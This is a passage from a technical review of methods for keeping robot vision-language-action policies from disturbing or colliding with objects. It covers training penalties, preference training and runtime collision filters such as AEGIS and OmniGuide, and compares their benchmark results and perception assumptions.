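This trial favours an adaptive penalty over a fixed one, whereas in ManipulaTHOR a fixed penalty did much better. The results probably differ because of how much the robots had learned before they were penalised. In SafeVLA, the policy could already do the tasks before any penalty applied. In ManipulaTHOR, the fixed penalty followed a first stage of training without penalties, but the adaptive penalty applied while the robot was still learning to carry things. Nobody has compared the two penalties in ManipulaTHOR starting from the same trained robot, but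 both trials support teaching the task first.

### Unfamiliar houses and impossible tasks

A penalty can only shape behaviour in situations the robot meets during training. Zhang and colleagues repeated their training for the object-finding task with the same method, but in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards. When tested in the usual houses, the resulting policy had a cost of 5.0, compared with 1.9 for the original, and its success rate was 64.5% rather than 86.5%. The new policy also had less practice navigating between rooms, so the missing hazards may not explain the whole difference. Coverage evidently matters for reinforcement learning too, even though the robot learns from its own mistakes.

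The constrained policy was trained on varied scenes and coped well with new ones, including the test houses, all of which were new to it. Changes to colours, lighting and materials raised its average number of violations per rollout by between 0.5 and 2.2, depending on the task, but it still committed far fewer than the ordinary policy did in unaltered houses. In a separate collection with 81 types of scene, including shops and hospitals, the constrained policy averaged 1.0 violation per rollout and the ordinary one 10.5. Their success rates were similar, at 39% and 37%.

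Zhang and colleagues also created scenes with new goals and unfamiliar instructions in which almost every rollout failed. The ordinary policy averaged 71.7 violations in these scenes, many of them repeated collisions, compared with 2.2 for the constrained policy. The constrained robot usually explored for a while and then largely stopped moving. Stopping is closer to the right response to an impossible request than going ahead with some other task, as the imitation-trained VLAs did.

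There is much less evidence from hardware. Zhang and colleagues ran a policy on a physical two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles effectively, but they give no success or collision rates. That robot received object positions estimated by a separate vision model, whereas the simulated policy worked directly from camera images.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises the Lagrangian approach for leaving some violations in place or making robots too cautious. A policy with many clean rollouts can meet a limit on average cost and still cause occasional severe accidents. *ShieldVLA* trains a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still stay out of unsafe states. Training maximises the task reward where the robot can do so, and concentrates on recovery near unsafe states. A vision-language model scores the safety of scenes against a written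 rubric, which removes the need to label costs by hand. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports an average cost 57% below SafeVLA's and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. That average covers many kinds of violation, so the effect on irrelevant objects could be larger or smaller.

### A penalty on estimated damage

Balaji and colleagues used the damage estimates from OopsieVerse as a penalty:

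$$r(s_t) = R_{\text{task}}(s_t) - w\,\big(d_{\text{mech}}(t) + d_{\text{therm}}(t) + d_{\text{fluid}}(t)\big)$$

The three damage terms are the health that objects lose to force, temperature and liquid at step *t*, and *w* is the weight of the penalty. Unlike the displacement penalty, this penalty is not reversed when the robot puts a damaged object back, and it is zero when the robot slides a sturdy object across the table.

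They tried the penalty in three ways:

| Task | Form of training | Safe completion without damage penalty | With damage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cereal box on a shelf | Steering a policy trained by imitation | 13% | 33% |
| Move a cup of water | Further training of a policy that began with imitation | 20% | 100% |
| Place a plate | Training from scratch | Almost 0% | Over 80% |

The shelving task is the most informative about irrelevant objects, because the shelf holds bottles and a wine glass. It also showed the smallest gain, about six more safe completions with 30 rollouts per policy. The policy there produces its movements by refining random noise, and the training adjusted only the starting noise, not the policy itself. This may have limited the improvement, since changing the noise can select gentler movements from those the policy can already make but probably can't add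 many new ones.

The plate result contrasts with the early stopping in ManipulaTHOR, where a penalty from the start usually ruined training. Training from scratch may have worked for the plate because placing it is a shorter job than carrying a pot across a kitchen, or because the robot could touch things lightly without penalty and so had more freedom to explore. Balaji and colleagues report only safe completion for these trials, so it is unclear how much of each gain came from gentler movement and how much from completing the task more often. Their tests on a physical arm covered imitation on filtered demonstrations, not these policies.

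### Learning from pairs of successful rollouts

Preference training compares two of the policy's own rollouts and makes the better one more likely, without needing a reward at every step. *SafeVLA-Bench* tested this on π0.5 in LIBERO-Spatial, where the policy already succeeded almost every time, so the success label could provide little further training signal.

The policy ran eight times from each of 200 starting states across the ten tasks. Of the 1,600 rollouts, 1,577 succeeded, but 202 of those successes broke a safety condition, almost always by moving a non-target object more than 5 mm. SafeVLA-Bench then paired safe and unsafe successes from the same starting state, which gave 607 pairs. Both rollouts in a pair began with the same layout and delivered the bowl, so they differed mainly in how the robot treated the other objects.

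For a safe rollout *e⁺* and an unsafe one *e⁻*, the training minimises:

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big\{\beta\big[(\ell_\theta(e^+)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(e^+))-(\ell_\theta(e^-)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(e^-))\big]\big\}\Big)+\mu\,\ell_\theta(e^+)$$

Here ℓ is the policy's average error in reproducing the actions of a rollout, and "ref" marks a frozen copy of the original policy. At the start, the two policies are identical, so the expression in square brackets is zero and the first term is log 2, or 0.69. If the error on the safe rollout then falls by 0.002 and the error on the unsafe one rises by 0.003, the first term drops to 0.31 with β at 200. This term also pushes the policy away from the unsafe actions, which behaviour cloning cannot do because it only pulls a policy towards recorded actions. The last term, with weight μ, keeps the policy close to the safe rollout. Without it, the loss could fall even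 if the policy got worse at reproducing both rollouts, as long as its error on the unsafe one rose faster.

The table compares preference training with further imitation of the policy's own rollouts. Every policy attempted the same 200 test episodes.

| Further training | Success | Safe rollouts | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 85.0% | 14.5% |
| Imitating random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% | 15.5% |
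| Imitating random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| Imitating safe successes, mainly from two difficult tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% | 11.5% |
| Preference pairs, average of three runs | 98.7% | 90.8% | 8.2% |

Preference training removed a little under half of the unsafe successes. All three runs improved on the original policy, but their safety rates ranged from 88.5% to 94.5%, a spread as wide as the average gain. *SafeVLA-Bench* doesn't break the improvement down by safety condition, but most of it probably came from disturbing irrelevant objects less, since displaced objects accounted for most of the violations.

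Nearly all of the gain came from two tasks, in which the robot must pick up a bowl that sits on a ramekin or next to a cookie box. These tasks accounted for 24 of the original policy's 29 unsafe successes, and for 9, 12 and 16 in the three runs after preference training. The other eight tasks had 5 before training and 2, 4 and 6 afterwards. The result doesn't show that the policy became more careful in general, because lifting a bowl off a small dish without shifting the dish is a narrow skill.

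Selecting only safe rollouts to imitate helped much less here than filtering demonstrations did in OopsieVerse, probably because 87% of π0.5's successes were already safe, so filtering barely changed the data. Each imitation variant was trained only once, so differences of one or two points are hard to interpret.

Preference training can go wrong in similar ways to other training on scores. The trial used the same 5 mm limit to label the pairs and to judge the result, so a policy could score better by nudging objects 4 mm instead of 6 mm. Among unsafe rollouts, the average severity index fell from about 0.71 to about 0.65 after preference training, which suggests that the remaining violations were only slightly milder.

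### Signals, success and unfamiliar scenes

The four main trials use different tasks and different definitions of harm, so their percentages can't rank the methods. They can be compared on what they require and how widely the researchers tested them:

| Trial | Signal needed in training | Effect on success | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Every object's position at each step | 82.7% to 80.1% | New scenes and target objects |
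| Zhang and colleagues | Five programmed checks for violations | Up by 2 to 4 points | New houses, altered appearance, other types of building |
| Balaji and colleagues | Forces, temperatures and liquids, with damage limits for each object | Not reported separately | The three training tasks |
| *SafeVLA-Bench* | A safe or unsafe label for each successful rollout | 99.5% to 98.7% | New starting states in the same ten tasks |

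None of the trials shows a large loss of success once the robot has learned its task. The displacement penalty fits the problem of irrelevant objects most closely because it covers every non-target object without a list of hazards. The cost limit has the best evidence of working in unfamiliar buildings, but most of its measured benefit comes from something other than protecting irrelevant objects. A natural next experiment would apply the cost limit to displacement and test it in those same buildings.

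The signals also determine whether a method could work outside a simulator. A home robot doesn't know the position of every cup to the millimetre, and it can't be left to break glasses over millions of training steps to learn how much force they withstand. *SafeDojo* (2026) tries to avoid such accidents by using a video model to predict the results of the robot's actions, then training a VLA to reduce the predicted safety costs. This depends on the video model predicting contact accurately enough to distinguish a near miss from a toppled glass.

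Preference training has the simplest signal, because a person could watch two videos and mark the one in which a non-target object moved. Collecting enough pairs is difficult. In the small trial on a physical arm in *SafeVLA-Bench*, only 1 of 26 successful rollouts displaced a non-target object. At that rate, which is very rough because it rests on one case, it would take about 4,400 successful rollouts to match the 170 unsafe successes used in the simulated pairs. Someone would also have to return every object to its starting position between attempts so that both rollouts in each pair began from the same scene.

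## Trials of correcting actions while the robot runs

Training that penalises disturbance has to be repeated for each new policy. Another approach leaves the trained policy unchanged and corrects its actions while the robot runs. Software checks each movement the policy outputs and changes any that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle.

### Control barrier functions

Many of these systems use a control barrier function, *h*, which measures the gap between the robot and an obstacle. It is positive while there is a gap, zero when the two touch and negative if they overlap. The robot may approach the obstacle, but the software limits how fast the gap can shrink, and the limit tightens as the gap closes:

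$$\dot h \ge -k\,h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the gap changes and *k* is a positive constant. If the robot starts with a gap and always meets this condition, *h* never falls below zero. At each step, the software chooses the action *u* that meets the condition and is closest to the policy's proposal:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -k\,h$$

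A proposal that already meets the condition goes through unchanged.

Suppose a gripper is moving straight towards a bottle. In AEGIS, a system that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA*, *k* is 10, a command of *u* moves the gripper at 0.2*u* metres per second, and the software acts 20 times a second. The condition becomes 0.2*u* ≤ 10*h*, or *u* ≤ 50*h*. If the policy keeps proposing *u* = 1, which is 20 cm per second, the correction works like this:

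| Gap | Largest command allowed | Command used | Gap one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 5 | 1 | 9 cm |
| 2 cm | 1 | 1 | 1 cm |
| 1 cm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 cm |
| 0.5 cm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 cm |

The software does nothing until the gap is below 2 cm. After that, each step halves the gap, so the gripper slows down and never touches the bottle, but it also never gets past it. In three dimensions, the condition restricts only movement towards the bottle, so the arm can get around it if the policy proposes some sideways movement. Otherwise the robot stays stuck in front of the bottle.

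### AEGIS and SafeLIBERO

To find the obstacle, AEGIS gives the instruction and a camera image to a general-purpose vision-language model, which names the single object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A second model locates that object in the image, and AEGIS uses depth readings to represent it as a cloud of points in space. AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the points, represents the gripper as another ellipsoid, and uses the distance between them as *h*. AEGIS doesn't protect any other object on the table or stop the rest of the arm from hitting the obstacle.

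Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in SafeLIBERO, which adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target and one with it across the robot's path, and each version has 50 rollouts, for a total of 1,600. A collision doesn't end the rollout. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026), the simulator detects collisions from the final positions of objects. The collision rate therefore roughly measures displacement.

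The table shows the results for π0.5 when it controlled both the position and the rotation of the gripper:

| Suite | No collision, π0.5 alone | No collision, with AEGIS | Success, π0.5 alone | Success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
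| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Success rose in three suites, partly because without corrections, the robot often knocked an obstacle over and then couldn't reach the target behind it. In the Long suite, success fell by 8 points, slightly more than the margin of error of about 7. Hu and colleagues observed that a correction can push the arm into positions rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones, from which the policy fails to recover. Any cloned policy is at risk of this kind of drift, but here the safety software causes it. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) points to the same drop in success and proposes planning a route around the obstacles before the robot moves.

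The two rates don't show how often the robot both finished the task and avoided a collision. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports this for a similar filter on SafeLIBERO. With the filter but without the paper's route-planning additions, 62.8% of rollouts succeeded and 47.2% succeeded without a collision, so about a quarter of the successes involved a collision. With the additions, the figures rose to 65.0% and 49.7%.

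AEGIS calculates a correction in 0.356 milliseconds, less than 2% of each control cycle. That figure appears to exclude the time the vision-language model takes to find the obstacle. Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a physical Franka arm, in two tasks with two obstacle arrangements each. They report that π0.5 alone hit the obstacles and that AEGIS steered around them, but they give no rates.

### Steering the policy as it generates actions

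A barrier filter reacts late, as the example shows. Policies such as π0.5 plan a chunk of ten actions at once, so software can check for collisions further ahead. English and colleagues do this while the policy is still refining the chunk from random noise. After each refinement, their software predicts the gripper's path, changes the chunk only as much as needed to keep the path clear, and returns it to the policy for the next refinement. The policy can then adapt its remaining movements to the detour.

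When the policies controlled only the gripper's position, this method avoided collisions in 82.8% of SafeLIBERO rollouts, compared with 77.9% for AEGIS. The difference in task success was larger, at 81.6% compared with 68.1% overall and 76.8% compared with 43.8% in the Long suite.

The comparison favours the new method in two ways. English and colleagues took obstacle positions directly from the simulator, but their figures for AEGIS match those Hu and colleagues obtained using cameras. The new method also seems to have had more time. Its rollouts averaged 484 steps on one version of an Object task, while Hu and colleagues stopped theirs after 300. Correcting the whole chunk may still be better for long tasks, but these results can't show by how much.

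Song, Le and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGuide*, also intervene during refinement, but they push the planned path away from obstacles instead of setting a limit. Leaving out a cap on the size of the push, each refinement is:

$$A \leftarrow A + \delta\,\big(v - \lambda \nabla \mathcal{L}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log D$$

*A* is the unfinished chunk of actions, *v* is the change the policy would make to it, and *D* is the distance from a point on the robot to the nearest obstacle. δ is the step size and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The push on that point is proportional to 1/*D*, so it is five times as strong at 2 cm as at 10 cm. In the kitchen tests, the push starts at 15 cm. The policy can still override it, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no guarantee.

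Their headline results are increases in success from 28.7% to 82.4% and in collision-free rollouts from 7.0% to 81.0%. One of their tests, in which a simulated robot turns a sink spout in a RoboCasa kitchen, shows the trade-off more clearly. The table gives the results as they applied the push to more points on the robot:

| Points pushed | Success | No collision with furniture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 8% |
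| Gripper only | 84% | 14% |
| Gripper and one other | 72% | 48% |
| Five points | 66% | 62% |

With 50 rollouts per row, the differences in success could be due to chance, but the reduction in collisions is too large for that. These collisions are between the robot's body and fixed furniture, so the results are only indirect evidence about objects unrelated to the task.

Song and colleagues also tested OmniGuide on a physical arm, with ten trials each for a fixed barrier, an obstacle that appeared suddenly and a person blocking the way. OmniGuide did better than both π0.5 alone and a method that corrected each chunk of actions after the policy had generated it. The guidance reduced the control rate from about 30 to about 15 updates per second.

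### Collisions that sliding hides

Robots that only move around a building have a similar problem. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) presents VLN-SAFE, a benchmark in which agents follow written directions through simulated homes. When an agent walks into a wall, the usual simulator setting lets it slide along the surface and carry on, so the collision barely affects the success rate.

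When six published agents could slide along obstacles, between 38.5% and 56.8% of their successful rollouts included a collision. Pham and colleagues then turned sliding off, so that obstacles blocked the agents. Success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and between 44% and 91% of the successes that had included a collision became failures. Some researchers detect collisions by checking whether the agent has stopped moving. With sliding on, this check missed 78–88% of the rollouts that contained a collision.

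Pham and colleagues added a guard that checks each forward step before the agent takes it. The guard rejects the step if depth readings predict a clearance of less than 5 cm, or if the agent has already got stuck trying the same step. After rejecting a step, it looks for the smallest turn that leads to a clear path, moves the agent one step that way, and returns control to the policy. The table shows the results with sliding turned off. A collision step is a forward step that an obstacle cuts short, and an unbroken run of collision steps counts as one separate collision.

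| Agent | Success, without and with guard | Collision steps per rollout | Separate collisions per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5%, 57.4% | 18.1, 3.2 | 2.60, 2.65 |
| ETPNav | 41.5%, 52.2% | 21.1, 3.0 | 2.15, 2.51 |
| OmniNav | 31.4%, 60.7% | 18.7, 7.1 | 3.36, 6.27 |
| StreamVLN | 27.7%, 50.1% | 201.5, 6.8 | 46.78, 6.29 |
| CMA | 12.1%, 24.7% | 299.8, 6.3 | 3.63, 5.78 |

The guard cut collision steps by 62% to 98% and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points, mostly by freeing agents that would have kept pushing against the same obstacle. But the number of separate collisions fell for only one agent. Pham and colleagues explain that the guard often splits one long push into several short contacts, and that the count would fall for every agent if nearby contacts were counted as one. When sliding was on, agents seldom got stuck, and the guard left success about the same but increased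 collision-free successes by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

VLN-SAFE counts a collision when the fixed map of walkable floor shortens a step. It doesn't simulate forces or objects that can fall over, and Pham and colleagues have not tested the guard on a physical robot. These results, like OmniGuide's, show that correcting actions can keep a robot from hitting walls and furniture. SafeLIBERO provides better evidence about loose objects.

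### What the guarantee assumes about perception

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if AEGIS has identified the right object and both ellipsoids enclose the things they represent. Collisions still occurred in 31% of rollouts with AEGIS. Hu and colleagues attribute some of these to parts of the arm that the barrier doesn't cover, but mainly blame errors in naming, locating or measuring the obstacle. For example, AEGIS discards the 20% of an obstacle's points farthest from its centre to remove stray readings, but this could also remove the neck of a wine bottle.

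A small error in distance is enough to make the filter fail. Suppose the camera places the bottle from the example 3 cm farther away than it is. At the moment of contact, the software still calculates a 3 cm gap and allows commands up to 1.5, so the gripper hits the bottle at full speed. With a 1 cm error, it hits at half speed. A wider safety margin would help, but it would also close off narrow gaps. Song and colleagues saw this trade-off when they added noise to OmniGuide's depth readings, which made obstacles appear larger. Collision-free rollouts rose from 48% to 74%, while success fell from 72% to 48%.

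Moving obstacles are harder, especially for a system that locates them only once, as VLSA does according to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026). In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), collisions occurred in 65.6% of rollouts without a filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with a filter that covers several parts of the arm. In about half of the collisions with the last filter, the simulator recorded no contact between the robot and the hazard, so something the robot was carrying may have hit the hazard.

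*WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and the held object, and treats every object that has no role in the task as an obstacle. On SafeLIBERO, 97.4% of rollouts disturbed none of the monitored objects, but only 59.4% also completed the task, so the robot failed safely in 38.0% of rollouts. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) also covers the whole arm and reports that collision-free rollouts rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, with a higher success rate than π0.5 alone. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues also ran their filter on a physical arm among clutter, people and moving obstacles. Their guarantee holds only if the perception system never underestimates an obstacle's size.

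### Objects the robot has to touch

These systems have to exempt some objects, because a filter that treated the target as an obstacle would stop the gripper just short of it. Zhen and colleagues exempt the target, its destination and whatever supports it. A robot carrying a bowl to a plate could therefore shove the plate across the table without triggering a correction. But if a jar blocks the only way to a mug, the software must recognise that the jar has to move, or it will keep the arm away and the task will fail.

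Grasping an object also changes what the robot can hit, because the object becomes part of the robot. A mug it has just grasped may already be closer to a glass than the barrier allows. Zhen and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't cover this transition. Wilkinson and colleagues face the same problem with the table, since a grasped object starts out touching it. Their filter then moves the object towards a safe distance, but can't guarantee that it was safe at the start.

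A collision filter may also do nothing when the policy chooses the wrong object. Suppose the instruction refers to one of two bowls and AEGIS has identified a milk carton as the obstacle. If the policy reaches for the wrong bowl along a clear path, AEGIS would not intervene. The filter by Zhen and colleagues should keep the arm away from the wrong bowl, which it treats as an obstacle, provided the software identifies the target correctly. If the software confuses the bowls in the same way as the policy, the filter exempts the wrong one and, as always, passes on the policy's command to close the gripper.

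OmniGuide can directly influence which object the robot chooses. A vision-language model marks the object that the instruction refers to, and a second field pulls the gripper towards it. When Song and colleagues added errors to the marked position in a test with several candidate objects, the success rate fell from 64% to 44%. On the physical arm, the software also removes from its obstacle map the parts of the scene that best match the instruction, which could leave a second, similar bowl unprotected.

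SafeLIBERO can't show how often these filters prevent wrong-object errors, because it uses LIBERO's familiar instructions. Running the filters with the changed instructions in LIBERO-CF would be a better test.
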